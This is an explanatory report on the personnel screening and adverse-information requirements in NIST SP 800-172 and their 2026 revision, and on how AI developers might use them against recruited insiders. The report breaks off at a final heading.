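# Enhanced personnel screening and adverse-information rules in NIST SP 800-172, and whether AI developers could use them

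## Who are these rules for, and what is a recruited insider?

NIST Special Publication 800-172 (SP 800-172) is a US government catalog of security requirements for organizations outside the federal government that hold sensitive federal data and may face attack by a foreign state. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, published the first edition in February 2021 as a supplement to a more basic catalog, SP 800-171. Most of the requirements concern computers, covering topics such as network design, passwords, software inventories, and the hunt for intruders. A few deal with training staff to recognize attacks, and two, the personnel security family, deal with whether staff can be trusted. Under requirement 3.9.1e, an organization screens its staff more closely than usual and reassesses them from time to time,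 and under 3.9.2e, it protects its systems if damaging information about a staff member comes to light.

Companies that develop advanced AI have a similar problem. Much of their value is in model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some employees have access to the weights, and a foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit one of them than to break into the network. NIST wrote its catalog for a different setting, though, and its scope depends on some terms from government contracting.

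### What CUI is and who holds it

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that law or policy requires people to protect. Examples include Social Security numbers and information that could expose weak points in critical infrastructure (Starks 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*). A 2010 executive order established the category. Before that, agencies used their own labels, such as "sensitive but unclassified" and "for official use only", and contractors had to work out what each one meant.

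Organizations outside the federal government hold a great deal of CUI. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), the first edition of SP 800-172, lists contractors that run email and cloud services for agencies, process health data or security clearances, and develop satellites and weapons systems. State and local governments, universities and independent research organizations also receive CUI.

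Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), CUI covers information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses for the government. It does not cover information that a private body keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor exists on an agency's behalf. A manufacturer's own trade secrets are therefore not CUI, even if a foreign state wants them. On a plain reading, neither are the weights of a model that a company trained for its own business, though the weights of a model built for an agency under contract could be.

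An industry source told Starks that many contractors, despite their best efforts, do not know exactly what counts as CUI, and that agencies do not always mark it clearly.

### Why an agency may ask for more than SP 800-171

The regulation sets SP 800-171 as the default for CUI on nonfederal systems, and an agency that wants stronger protection for ordinary CUI has to write it into an agreement. The default is based on "moderate" harm from a leak, which in federal usage means a serious adverse effect on an organization or individuals, while "high" means a severe or catastrophic one.

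Ross and colleagues say SP 800-171 may fall short when the data belongs to a critical program or a high value asset. Agencies define critical programs differently. For the Defense Department, a critical program is one that significantly increases capability or mission effectiveness, or that extends the expected life of an essential system. A high value asset is information or a system so important that its loss would seriously harm the government or the country.

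Mulvaney (2018), in *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies*, a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, gave agencies three grounds for calling something a high value asset:

- The information, or the system that handles it, is of high value to the government or to its adversaries.
- The agency could not carry out its primary essential functions in time without it.
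- It serves a critical function in keeping the federal civilian government secure.

Agencies make most of these designations themselves, though the budget office and the Department of Homeland Security can also make them. The first ground is broad, since an adversary's interest alone can be enough. But the label applies only to federal information and federal information systems, and it excludes national security systems, such as those critical to military and intelligence operations, which have separate rules.

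Two engineering drawings may carry the same CUI marking and need different treatment. If one shows a part for an ordinary truck and the other a part for a new missile, a foreign intelligence service is far more likely to try to steal the missile drawing. NIST's reasoning, as Ross and colleagues explain it, is that CUI belonging to a critical program or high value asset is at greater risk because capable attackers are more likely to target it. They do not think CUI as a category needs greater protection.

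They call such an attacker an advanced persistent threat, meaning an adversary with the expertise and resources to create its own openings by hacking, physical means and deception. It pursues its aims repeatedly over a long period and adapts as defenders respond. It may want to steal information, disrupt an operation, or only get into position to do either later. The definition does not mention governments, but *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, generally associates these attackers with states such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Ross and colleagues say the requirements in SP 800-171 "are not designed to address" these attackers.

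### How SP 800-172 comes to bind anyone

The requirements in SP 800-172 bind a nonfederal organization only when a federal agency puts them in a contract, grant or other agreement. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), known as Revision 3, kept that condition when it replaced the 2021 edition in May 2026. The agency chooses which requirements to include, and NIST does not expect any agency to want all of them.

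Many requirements contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters, for details such as how often to repeat a check. In the 2021 edition, the agency fills these in, preferably after talking to the contractor, and the values become part of the requirement. The contractor can keep the enhanced requirements from applying to the rest of its business by putting the sensitive data on a separate, walled-off part of its network. If it lacks the staff or structure to meet a requirement as written, it may use an equally effective alternative.

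Defense contractors already work under CUI rules, and a pending regulation would extend similar rules to contractors of most other agencies. Those contractors would have to meet SP 800-171 and report breaches within 72 hours. Lawyers told Starks in October 2026 that the regulation could arrive by the end of the year. A contractor that fell short could face penalties under the False Claims Act, which the government uses against companies that misstate what they deliver. The regulation would not automatically require SP 800-172.

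A company with no federal contract can still use the catalog, because NIST's notice at the front of the 2021 edition allows nongovernmental organizations to use it voluntarily and free of copyright. An AI developer could adopt the two personnel requirements as its own policy. It would have to choose every parameter itself, without an agency to tell it which checks are deep enough, and it would have no contract clause to cite if an employee objected.

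### What the baseline already asks about staff

The 2021 edition builds on Revision 2 of SP 800-171 (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020). Revision 2 has two personnel requirements, and CSF Tools' *Personnel Security* reproduces both. Under requirement 3.9.1, an organization must "screen individuals prior to authorizing access to organizational systems containing CUI". NIST describes screening as assessing a person's conduct, integrity, judgment, loyalty, reliability and stability, but does not prescribe a particular check.

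Under requirement 3.9.2, the organization must protect its systems when people leave or transfer, both during the change and afterwards. In practice, it collects identification cards, keys, building passes, login tokens and technical manuals, and it may hold an exit interview to remind the person of obligations that continue after the job ends.

Together these requirements cover the beginning and end of someone's access. An engineer who passes the check at 25 may hold the same access at 45, and neither requires another review in those twenty years unless the engineer changes jobs. People's finances, loyalties and family circumstances change in that time, and so does their value to a foreign service. Requirements 3.9.1e and 3.9.2e fill part of this gap.

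### Four kinds of insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider in *Defining Insider Threats* as anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors, cleaners and repair staff as well as employees. When judging a screening rule, it helps to sort insiders by how the harm starts.

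A recruited insider is someone with legitimate access who later agrees, or gives in to pressure, to work for an outside party. Suppose an engineer has spent six years at a satellite company and has run up debts. A "consultant" the engineer met at a conference pays for a harmless market summary, then for a slightly more sensitive one, and eventually asks for test data. CISA classifies cases like this as collusive threats. Its description focuses mostly on cybercriminals who recruit insiders for fraud, intellectual property theft or espionage, but governments recruit insiders in the same way.

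A planted insider works for the outside party before applying for the job. For example, a systems administrator might use a stranger's name and work history to get a remote job, then send a foreign service whatever the job gives access to. CISA's typology does not list planted insiders separately. The distinction matters for screening because a planted insider has something to hide at the background check, such as a false name, an invented employer or an existing tie, while there was nothing of the kind to find when the satellite engineer was hired.

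Self-motivated insiders act for themselves. CISA describes people who want to "get even" after missing a promotion or a bonus, and others who steal proprietary data in the hope of helping their careers. A designer who copies the company's drawings before leaving for a competitor is a self-motivated insider. If the designer later offers the drawings to a foreign government, and it accepts and asks for more, the designer becomes a recruited insider, even though the government didn't make the first approach.

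Careless insiders mean no harm. They might leave a storage device on a train, hold a secure door open for a stranger, or mistype an address and email a sensitive file to a competitor. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview hosted by the University of Nebraska at Omaha, separates honest mistakes from lack of care because the remedies differ. Better training and procedures may prevent mistakes, while more engaged workers may be less negligent. Neither problem has much to do with loyalty, and a background check does little to prevent either.

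### Why recruited and planted insiders matter most against a state

All four kinds of insider can do serious damage, and hackers often get in through a careless employee. A state gains most from recruited and planted insiders because it can direct them. An angry designer usually acts once and takes whatever is within reach, but a recruited engineer can take requests, wait for the right version of a file, stay in the job for years and get professional help staying hidden. The attacker in NIST's definition uses deception as well as hacking, has time, and changes its approach when a defense stops it. If a company makes its network very hard to break into, such an attacker has more reason to target the staff.

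A trusted person's login also gets past defenses that would stop a stranger. Consider an employee whose job includes reading a protected design file:

- The firewall keeps outsiders off the network, and the employee is already inside.
- The login system confirms the user's identity, and it really is that user.
- Encryption makes a stolen disk unreadable, but the system decrypts the file for anyone with permission to open it.
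- A check on the device finds an approved company laptop in good order.

Searches for intruders may not help either. SP 800-172 calls for threat hunting, in which analysts look for traces such as malicious code, unusual file changes and odd network traffic. An employee who opens a file for work and photographs the screen leaves none of these. The access log will show that the employee opened the file, as it will for every honest colleague who opened it.

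Some technical measures do constrain insiders. NIST SP 800-172 includes dual authorization (3.1.1e), or two-person control, which requires two authorized people to approve certain commands or changes. An outside party would then have to recruit two people, and the catalog suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. But a company can apply this only to selected operations, because little engineering would get done if engineers needed a second person's approval to open every file.

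Administrators are a harder case because they can often change the controls themselves. NIST's glossary describes a privileged user as one who is "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users cannot. At an AI company, theft is only part of the danger from such users. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA's revised guide, issued that September, warns that insiders with privileged access could poison training data or alter a model's parameters.

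A company has to decide whether to trust the person behind a login, and to revisit that decision as the person's life changes. With requirements 3.9.1e and 3.9.2e, NIST tries to put those decisions on a schedule and attach a response to adverse information. An AI developer that wanted to adopt them would face two questions. Could a private firm lawfully screen its staff this closely, repeat the checks, and cut off access because of what it learned? And would doing so stop someone a foreign service had recruited?

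## What do the two requirements ask an organization to do?

NIST wrote each personnel requirement as one sentence, followed by a short discussion. Ross and colleagues state that the discussion is for information and does not extend the requirement. A contractor therefore has to meet only the sentence itself, and both sentences omit things a reader might expect.

### The wording of 3.9.1e

Under 3.9.1e, an organization must conduct "enhanced personnel screening" for individuals and "reassess individual positions and access to CUI". The requirement has two organization-defined parameters, the kind of screening and how often to reassess.

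The first parameter mostly determines what an organization must do, because NIST does not define enhanced screening. Its only example is additional background checks. An agency could fill in the blank with a search of criminal records in every county where a person has lived, a credit report, or interviews with former colleagues. NIST also notes that an agency can use a contract to extend some or all of the government's vetting to a contractor's staff. The depth of the vetting should match the risk that a person's position and access create.

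Enhanced screening examines more closely the six qualities that the baseline check already covers, which include conduct, reliability, loyalty and stability. Screeners can judge some of these partly from records, such as convictions for conduct and work history for reliability. Loyalty rarely leaves a record, so a screener has to infer it from a person's ties, travel and finances, and two screeners may reach different conclusions from the same file. NIST sets no passing mark, and 3.9.1e does not specify what the organization should do about someone who does badly.

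The second half of the sentence is about "positions and access", which are facts about jobs and permissions. Suppose a technician moved to the purchasing department two years ago and can still open the missile drawings. A yearly review of positions and access would catch that. It would not necessarily reveal that the technician has since run up large debts, because the reviewer doesn't need to look into the technician's life.

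The frequency parameter applies to the reassessment, not the screening. Read literally, 3.9.1e would let an organization screen each person once and afterwards review only the jobs. NIST probably meant people to be reassessed too, since its discussion refers to "personnel reassessment activities". But an agency that wants rescreening should write it into the first parameter, for example as a credit check at hiring and every two years after that.

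### The wording of 3.9.2e

Requirement 3.9.2e has no parameters. The organization must protect its systems "if adverse information develops or is obtained about individuals with access to CUI". The two verbs cover information that arises inside the company, such as a failed audit, and information from outside, such as a police report. In the discussion, NIST narrows the trigger to information that calls into question whether the person should still have access, which a parking ticket normally would not.

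NIST's two examples of a response are to stop or limit the person's further access, which prevents new losses, and to audit what the person has already done, which may show what is missing. These protect the CUI "while the adverse information is resolved", so NIST has temporary measures in mind. NIST does not mention dismissing the person or telling the agency.

Requirement 3.9.2e sets no deadline either, so a company could take three weeks to restrict an engineer's access without exceeding a stated time limit. NIST does set time limits elsewhere in the catalog. For example, requirement 3.6.2e has a parameter for how quickly a team must be able to respond to a cyber incident.

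Because of the word "if", the duty in 3.9.2e begins once adverse information exists and has reached the organization. The requirement doesn't include a duty to look for it. Searching is covered by other requirements, which an agency has to select separately. Requirement 3.14.2e calls for ongoing monitoring of systems for suspicious behavior, and 3.11.2e calls for threat hunting. The Defense Department selected 3.9.2e and 3.11.2e from the 2021 catalog, but not 3.9.1e or 3.14.2e, for Level 3 of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the top tier of its security certification for contractors.

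Companies with access to classified information must have an insider threat program, which 3.9.2e does not require. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees most of these companies for the Defense Department. Its *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) reminds them that the program must enable "the gathering, integration, and reporting" of warning signs.

The adverse-information requirement makes protection conditional on the information turning up, and the official assessment procedure does not test whether an organization searches for it. Someone could object that an organization cannot "ensure" protection if it never looks, and practitioners do seem to read the requirement broadly. ND-ISAC's *CMMC Requirement PS.L3-3.9.2E*, a help page from a defense industry group that shares security information, directs contractors to guides on screening, continuous monitoring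 and insider threat programs. Following them would be sensible, but the objection reads more into the requirement than its wording supports.

### What NIST expects the requirements to do to an attacker

NIST labels every enhanced requirement with at least one of three protection strategies: designing systems to keep attackers out, limiting the damage attackers do once inside, and building systems that keep working under attack. Both personnel requirements fall only under the second, which NIST calls damage-limiting operations. This strategy covers measures that help an organization detect successful compromises and limit their effects, including the effects of compromises it never detects.

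That label is slightly surprising for screening, which many people think of as a way of keeping the wrong people out. It makes more sense for 3.9.1e if the organization already employs someone who is helping an attacker, and the reassessment leads it to withdraw that person's access. Dual authorization carries both the first label and the second.

NIST also names the effects that each requirement could have on an adversary. The last column below applies its definitions to a recruited insider.

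| Requirement | Effect | What NIST means by it | What it could mean for a recruited insider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.9.1e | Expunge | Remove resources that are unsafe or under suspicion | The company withdraws access from someone who does badly in a check |
| 3.9.1e | Exert | Make the attacker spend more effort or resources | The foreign service has to find someone with a clean record, or work harder to hide the relationship |
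| 3.9.2e | Reduce | Decrease the degree of damage | The company closes off the remaining files after learning about the person |

NIST wrote these definitions for computer systems. Its example of expunging is replacing software with a clean copy, which deletes any malicious code hidden in the old one. A company can be fairly confident in a fresh copy of a program, but it cannot restore an employee to a known good state, and a clean background check does not prove that the person is trustworthy.

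NIST does not label either requirement "detect", a label it gives to awareness training and threat hunting, among others. It does not label either one "deter", although a company known for repeated checks might put off some recruiters, or some employees who were thinking of selling information. The labels describe potential effects, which NIST did not measure, and it warns that no effect is complete, even for a label such as "expunge".

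### How an assessor checks 3.9.1e

*Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and Dempsey, 2022) breaks each requirement into statements that an assessor marks "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". NIST replaced both this procedure and the catalog in May 2026. Assessors examine documents, interview staff, and test processes or equipment to compare what happens with what should happen. The procedure lists things to look at for each requirement, but assessors need not use the whole list.

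For 3.9.1e, two statements confirm that someone has filled in the parameters. The other four cover what the organization did:

- [a] It has identified the individuals who need enhanced screening.
- [b] It has identified the positions that need access to CUI.
- [c] It has carried out the screening.
- [d] It has reassessed positions and access as often as the parameter says.

Statement [a] implies that the enhanced checks don't have to cover everyone. A contractor with 200 users might apply them only to a dozen administrators if its agreement with the agency allows that.

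The evidence includes the screening policy, the criteria and the records of people who have been screened. It also covers the system's developers. NIST derived both personnel requirements from two controls in SP 800-53, its larger catalog of security controls, and one of those controls is about screening developers. An assessor can confirm from this evidence that the checks took place on schedule, but none of the statements covers whether the checks would find anything.

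### How an assessor checks 3.9.2e

There are four statements for 3.9.2e:

- [a] The organization has identified the individuals with access to CUI.
- [b] It has defined adverse information about them.
- [c] It has identified the systems they can reach.
- [d] It has mechanisms in place to protect those systems if adverse information turns up.

The requirement has no blank for an agency to fill, but statement [b] still requires the organization to define adverse information, and that definition determines when its duty to act begins. A company that counts only felony convictions will rarely have to act, while one that also counts unexplained foreign income will have to act more often, sometimes against people who have done nothing wrong.

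The assessor can examine the personnel policy, screening records, system design documents, the list of access authorizations, and a list of people the organization considers a higher risk. The suggested interviewees are staff responsible for personnel security, information security, purchasing and screening. They do not include supervisors or coworkers, who may be the first to notice that something has changed.

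The list of tests is odder. Its two entries are the organization's screening processes and the mechanisms that support them. Neither involves switching off an account, although the main action under 3.9.2e is to restrict someone's access. A thorough assessor could ask for a demonstration, since Ross and colleagues let assessors adapt the procedure, but another could mark [d] satisfied after reading a well-written policy.

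### The Defense Department's definition of adverse information

For statement [b], DoD's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 3* (2024), which does not have the force of law, defines adverse information as "any information that negatively reflects the integrity or character of an individual". Such information bears on the person's ability to safeguard sensitive information such as CUI. It can be as simple as a report that someone sent sensitive material outside the organization or used unapproved software. DoD lists police reports, reported violations of company policy and the loss of a security clearance as possible sources.

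The department also recommends that the organization confirm which resources the person can reach, check that safeguards cover them, and examine the logs for attempts to do anything unauthorized. Depending on its policy, the organization may monitor the person more closely or restrict their access until it has reviewed the matter.

The definition comes from the Defense Security Service's *Industrial Security Letter* (2011), which that agency's successor, DCSA, revised in 2020. The letter concerned employees with security clearances and the protection of classified information, and the Defense Department adapted the definition to CUI. The guide omits some of the letter's examples, including illegal drugs, heavy drinking, and wage garnishments or other signs of financial instability. Like 3.9.2e, the letter covered information "coming to [contractors'] attention" and did not require them to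 look for it.

The source of the definition is also out of date. DCSA's *Industry Tools* page lists the agency's letters from 2019 and earlier, including the 2011 group, as no longer in effect, because the Defense Department cancelled the manual behind them in December 2021. The current regulation for cleared staff, eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*, has a similar definition but adds information "that the individual constitutes an insider threat", which the Level 3 guide lacks. Statement [b] leaves the definition to the organization, so a contractor can add that phrase.

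### Does the shoplifting example resemble espionage?

The DoD guide illustrates 3.9.2e with an employee convicted of shoplifting. A manager learns of the conviction and tells human resources, which confirms it with a criminal background check. The manager then has the employee's access monitored more closely for signs of an insider threat. Human resources continues to investigate, and the manager stays in contact so that the company can take stronger action if necessary, such as removing the employee's access.

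The department matches the report and the background check to statements [a], [b] and [c], and the monitoring to [d]. The match is loose because a background check can confirm a conviction but does not show which systems the employee can access, which is the subject of [c].

The shoplifting example has some relevance to espionage, because shoplifting is dishonest and a person who does it may be short of money, which a recruiter could exploit. It is also reasonable to start with closer monitoring and keep stronger measures in reserve when the evidence reveals little about the person's work.

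In other respects the two cases are very different. A court has already settled the facts of the shoplifting, and anyone with access to the record can confirm them. An employer seldom learns of espionage from a conviction, because by then the case is over. The employer is more likely to notice an unexplained payment, an unusual trip or a download that doesn't fit the person's project, any of which may be innocent. A criminal background check on that person will probably find nothing.

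Closer monitoring also makes more sense for the shoplifter than for the engineer. Nothing suggests that the shoplifter wants the company's drawings, so the company loses little by watching. An engineer who photographs drawings on the screen would look no different under closer monitoring, and the company could lose more drawings each week it watches.

The examples in the 2011 letter are somewhat more relevant to espionage, since they include financial trouble and the unauthorized release of information. Neither the letter nor the guide lists foreign payments or foreign contacts as an example of adverse information.

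### An engineer with undisclosed payments

A hypothetical company of 300 people makes fuel valves for a missile. Its contract includes 3.9.2e, and forty employees can open the valve drawings, which are CUI. The accounts department receives a misdirected email from a consulting firm abroad. The attached payment notice lists three payments over the past year, totaling $24,000, to an engineer who has worked at the company for nine years and has never mentioned them.

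For statement [a], the security manager checks whether the engineer has access to CUI. This takes a minute if the access list is current, but longer if people have also gained access informally, for example when a colleague added them to a shared project folder.

Statement [b] is harder. If the company has copied the Defense Department's definition, the manager has to argue that the payments reflect badly on the engineer's integrity, and many honest engineers do paid work on the side. A company rule that staff must report foreign income would make the question much easier, because the engineer would have broken it and the department lists policy violations among its examples of adverse information.

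For [c], the manager lists everything the engineer can reach: the drawing database, a server with test results, a folder the company shares with a supplier, and a laptop with copies of drawings for work on the road. The laptop is easy to forget, and the engineer would still have those copies after the database account was closed.

Statement [d] is about the response. That afternoon the manager suspends the engineer's access to the database, the server and the folder, and collects the laptop. An analyst goes through a year of logs and finds that the engineer opened sixty drawings, including eleven for a valve the engineer has never worked on.

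The restrictions stay in place while the company investigates. If the payments were fees for translating published standards, and the engineer opened the eleven drawings to help a colleague, the company can restore access. If the engineer has no explanation, the company has good reason to keep access closed and contact the agency. In this case 3.9.2e has roughly the "reduce" effect it is labeled with, because the engineer's accounts and laptop no longer give access to more material, though the company does not recover anything the engineer has already passed on.

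### A program that passes the assessment and misses the engineer

Now suppose the consulting firm types the right address. The company still has a current access list, the Defense Department's definition, an inventory of systems, and a written procedure that names the manager who can suspend accounts. An assessor reads the documents, interviews the head of security, follows one recent hire through the screening process, and correctly finds all four statements satisfied.

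Meanwhile, the payments go to a bank account abroad, and the engineer photographs drawings for another fourteen months. No adverse information reaches the company, so 3.9.2e never requires it to act.

Adding 3.9.1e might not change the outcome. Suppose the agency chooses a criminal-records search and a credit check at hiring, with a reassessment of positions and access every year. The engineer passed both checks nine years ago. Each year the company correctly confirms that the engineer still designs valves and needs the drawings. Even a yearly credit check could mislead the company, because the engineer's credit report would improve if the engineer used the money to pay off debts.

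A company can also miss a case when its employees already have the information. The travel desk may know that the engineer has twice extended a business trip to visit the same city. A colleague may have heard about the consulting, and the engineer's supervisor may have noticed questions about another team's valve. None of these facts looks adverse on its own, and none of these people works in security. Under 3.9.2e, nobody has to put the facts together. The "integration" that DCSA expects of cleared contractors is meant to ensure that someone does.

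To better protect its drawings from this engineer, the company would need to do more than the assessor checks. It could require staff to report outside work and foreign income, give colleagues and other departments a way to pass concerns to security, and make one person responsible for reading the reports together. It could also rehearse a suspension and time how long it takes to cut off all access to the drawings. The two requirements are worded broadly enough to allow all of this. An agency could write repeat checks into the parameter for 3.9.1e, and the company could include unreported foreign income in its own definition of adverse information.

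A reporting rule would help the company even though a recruited engineer who is selling drawings will probably leave the form blank. Any later evidence of the payments would also be evidence of a broken rule, and the security manager could act on that without first having to prove espionage.

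## Do the two requirements still apply after the 2026 revision?

The adverse-information requirement, 3.9.2e, still applies to defense contractors that need CMMC Level 3. The screening requirement, 3.9.1e, applies only to contractors whose agreement with an agency includes it. NIST's draft of the new catalog withdrew both because the baseline catalog, SP 800-171, now covers their subjects. But when the final version came out in May 2026, the Defense Department was still using older editions of both catalogs, and its contractors must follow those until it changes its rules.

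### What NIST withdrew

Ross and colleagues published the final public draft of Revision 3 in September 2025 and took comments until mid-November. The draft marks 3.9.1e and 3.9.2e, renumbered 03.09.01E and 03.09.02E, as withdrawn and lists the SP 800-171 requirements that address each subject. For 3.9.1e it lists 03.09.01, on screening, and for 3.9.2e it lists 03.01.01, on managing accounts, and 03.09.01. These SP 800-171 numbers are from its Revision 3, published in May 2024. The notes to reviewers mention the removal of "outdated and redundant" requirements, and the pointers to SP 800-171 suggest that NIST considered 3.9.1e and 3.9.2e redundant.

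NIST released the final version of SP 800-172 Revision 3 on May 13, 2026. It skipped Revisions 1 and 2 to match the numbering of SP 800-171, so a reference to "Revision 2" of SP 800-172 usually means the 2021 edition.

NIST may have changed which requirements it withdrew between the draft and the final version. The law firm's alert *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* counts 80 new requirements, 12 withdrawn and 12 significantly changed, but does not list the withdrawn ones. The total is consistent with the draft, which has ten withdrawals in the personnel, risk assessment and system integrity families alone. A compliance vendor's summary, Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-172 Revision 3 Final* (2026), confirms that the personnel family survives and that NIST dropped redundant requirements, but does not name them either. NIST's own announcement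 emphasizes access controls, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains, and does not mention personnel. An agency drafting a contract should check the status of each requirement in the PDF of the final version, which NIST treats as authoritative.

### Old and new wording

The table compares the two 2021 requirements with the baseline requirements that the draft names as their replacements.

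| Subject | 2021 edition of SP 800-172 | SP 800-171 Revision 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks before access | Enhanced screening, of a kind the agency specifies (3.9.1e) | Screening, with no call for extra depth (03.09.01) |
| Later checks | Reassess positions and access at a set frequency (3.9.1e) | Rescreen people under conditions that someone must define (03.09.01) |
| Trigger for protecting systems | Adverse information "develops or is obtained" about a person (3.9.2e) | The organization discovers "significant risks associated with individuals" (03.01.01) |
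| Response | Protect the systems, by means the organization chooses (3.9.2e) | Disable the person's accounts (03.01.01) |
| Contractors covered | Those whose agreements include the requirement | Those whose agreements call for this revision of the baseline |

Rescreening has moved from the enhanced tier to the baseline. Unlike 3.9.1e, 03.09.01 explicitly addresses rescreening, and it applies to everyone with access to the system, while 3.9.1e could apply to selected staff only.

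The blank in 03.09.01 is for conditions, though, and these don't have to be dates. A company could rescreen people when they apply for administrator rights or return from a long absence. An engineer who did neither might never be screened again. NIST expects a federal agency, or several agencies together, to fill in such blanks. If they don't, the contractor has to choose the conditions itself, and it has an obvious incentive to choose cheap ones.

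Agencies lose the ability to set the depth of screening, because the new baseline has no blank for the kind of screening. An agency that wants interviews or a credit report has to put them in the contract some other way.

The review of positions and access mostly survives, although the draft's pointer for 3.9.1e doesn't list the requirements that cover it. Under 03.01.05, an organization reviews the privileges of each role or class of users at a set frequency and removes those that are no longer needed. Under 03.01.01, someone must notify the account managers within a set time when a person transfers or no longer needs the information. For the technician who moved to purchasing, a prompt notice would end access to the missile drawings sooner than a yearly review would. If nobody sends the notice, a review by role might miss a permission that a colleague gave to the technician individually.

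### A higher bar for cutting off access

The replacement for 3.9.2e keeps less of the original requirement. Requirement 03.01.01 is mainly about managing accounts, and significant risk is one of five reasons for disabling an account. The others are that the account has expired, has been inactive too long, no longer belongs to anyone, or violates the organization's policy.

NIST explains in its discussion that people who pose a significant risk include those for whom "reliable evidence" indicates either that they intend to use authorized access to cause harm or that adversaries will cause harm through them. The clause about adversaries describes a recruited insider better than anything in 3.9.2e, and it fits an employee under pressure who does not want to harm the company.

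Reliable evidence is a much higher standard than adverse information. Under 3.9.2e, the company could immediately restrict the access of the valve engineer with the undisclosed foreign payments. Under 03.01.01, a careful lawyer could argue that the payments are not reliable evidence of anything harmful and that the accounts can stay open for now. The evidence might become reliable once an analyst found the eleven drawings unrelated to the engineer's work, but by then the engineer would have had more time to copy files.

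The draft also points to 03.09.01, under which a company can make adverse information a condition for rescreening. The engineer would then get a second background check, but this would not close any accounts in the meantime. The draft's two replacements therefore leave out the interim protection that 3.9.2e was meant to provide, unless the company adds it.

The new response is also narrower. Under 3.9.2e, a company could close one folder and leave the rest of the job intact, whereas disabling the accounts stops nearly all the person's work. A manager may hesitate to do that to a colleague of nine years because of one email, and so may do nothing. Disabling the accounts also wouldn't recover the laptop with copies of the drawings.

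The change has some benefits. An assessor can easily check whether a company disabled an account, whereas "protected" could mean almost anything. Requirement 03.01.01 also includes a duty to monitor how people use their accounts, which 3.9.2e lacked, so it may produce some of the evidence it depends on. NIST advises close coordination among business owners, system administrators, human resources and legal staff before a company disables a high-risk person's accounts. The higher bar also protects honest employees from losing access over a rumor.

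The discussion is not binding, so a company can adopt a lower threshold, for example by counting an unexplained foreign payment as a significant risk. Like 3.9.2e, the rule has no deadline for acting on such a risk. The time limits in 03.01.01 cover other events, such as transfers and departures.

### The two additions in the draft

Ross and colleagues added two requirements to the personnel family in the draft. Both are labeled as designs that keep attackers out, and their listed effect is "preempt", which means stopping an attack before it can begin. Both personnel requirements in the 2021 edition were damage-limiting, so the family in the draft no longer has a requirement for the period after a trusted person has started working for someone else.

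#### Access agreements (03.09.03E)

Under this requirement, an organization writes access agreements for systems that hold CUI, reviews them at a set frequency, and has people sign them before getting access. People sign again when the agreement changes or at another set frequency. Examples include nondisclosure agreements, rules of behavior and conflict-of-interest agreements. Signers acknowledge that they have read the rules and agree to follow them.

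NIST took this requirement from a control that it had left out of SP 800-171. Most companies already ask new employees to sign something similar, so it is an odd fit for a catalog meant to defend against state-level attackers.

It may still help against a recruited insider, in the same way as a rule on reporting outside income. If the valve company's conflict-of-interest agreement covered outside payments and everyone signed it each year, the engineer would have had to disclose the consulting or sign falsely. But an ordinary nondisclosure agreement wouldn't mention consulting fees.

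#### Citizenship requirements (03.09.04E)

The organization must verify that people who use a system holding CUI meet its citizenship requirements, which the text leaves blank for the organization to define. NIST notes that organizations may require US citizenship for access to CUI associated with a high value asset or critical program. The requirement applies to anyone with access to the system, so it can cover an administrator who never opens a file containing CUI.

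An agency could fill the blank in several ways. myctrl.tools' *PS-3(4) Personnel Screening*, a reference page on the control behind 03.09.04E, reproduces the Defense Department's values for cloud systems. Under these values, ordinary users can be US citizens, US nationals or "U.S. persons", a category that generally includes permanent residents. Foreign personnel can also be users if department policy allows it and the responsible official approves. The values include no such exception for administrators.

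Citizenship is much easier to verify than loyalty, since a passport is enough in most cases. But it is a weak predictor of later recruitment, because citizens can also run up debts or accept payments. A company that adopted the rule without a contract requiring it would also have to consider the law on citizenship discrimination.

### Which text binds whom

A requirement that NIST has withdrawn can still be an obligation, because the contract or regulation that cites it determines which edition applies.

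| Organization | What applies | 3.9.1e | 3.9.2e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense contractor at CMMC Level 2 | SP 800-171 Revision 2 | No | No |
| Defense contractor at CMMC Level 3 | SP 800-171 Revision 2, plus 24 requirements from the 2021 edition | No | Yes |
| Contractor whose agreement names the 2021 edition | The requirements the agency selected | If selected | If selected |
| Contractor whose agreement names Revision 3 | The requirements the agency selected | Withdrawn in the draft | Withdrawn in the draft |
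| Company with no federal contract | Nothing under these catalogs | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The contract clause for CMMC took effect on November 10, 2025, according to DARPA (2026), the Defense Department's research agency. A contractor seeking Level 3 must first earn Level 2 certification from an outside assessor, then implement the 24 enhanced requirements, which the department's own assessment center checks. The *CMMC Assessment Guide* from the department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) still uses NIST's 2022 assessment procedure, which NIST has since replaced. A contractor can therefore still fail an assessment over a requirement that NIST's draft withdrew.

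The guide has 3.9.2e as its only personnel requirement, and that entry doesn't explain why 3.9.1e was left out. The blanks in 3.9.1e can't be the whole explanation, because the department filled blanks elsewhere, such as by setting 24 hours as the time for deploying an incident response team. Two plausible reasons, though both are guesses, are cost and existing security clearances. Each deeper check on staff costs money, while a written plan for handling adverse information is fairly cheap. The department may also have thought that clearances already covered the people it worried about most.

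### The gap between the two catalogs

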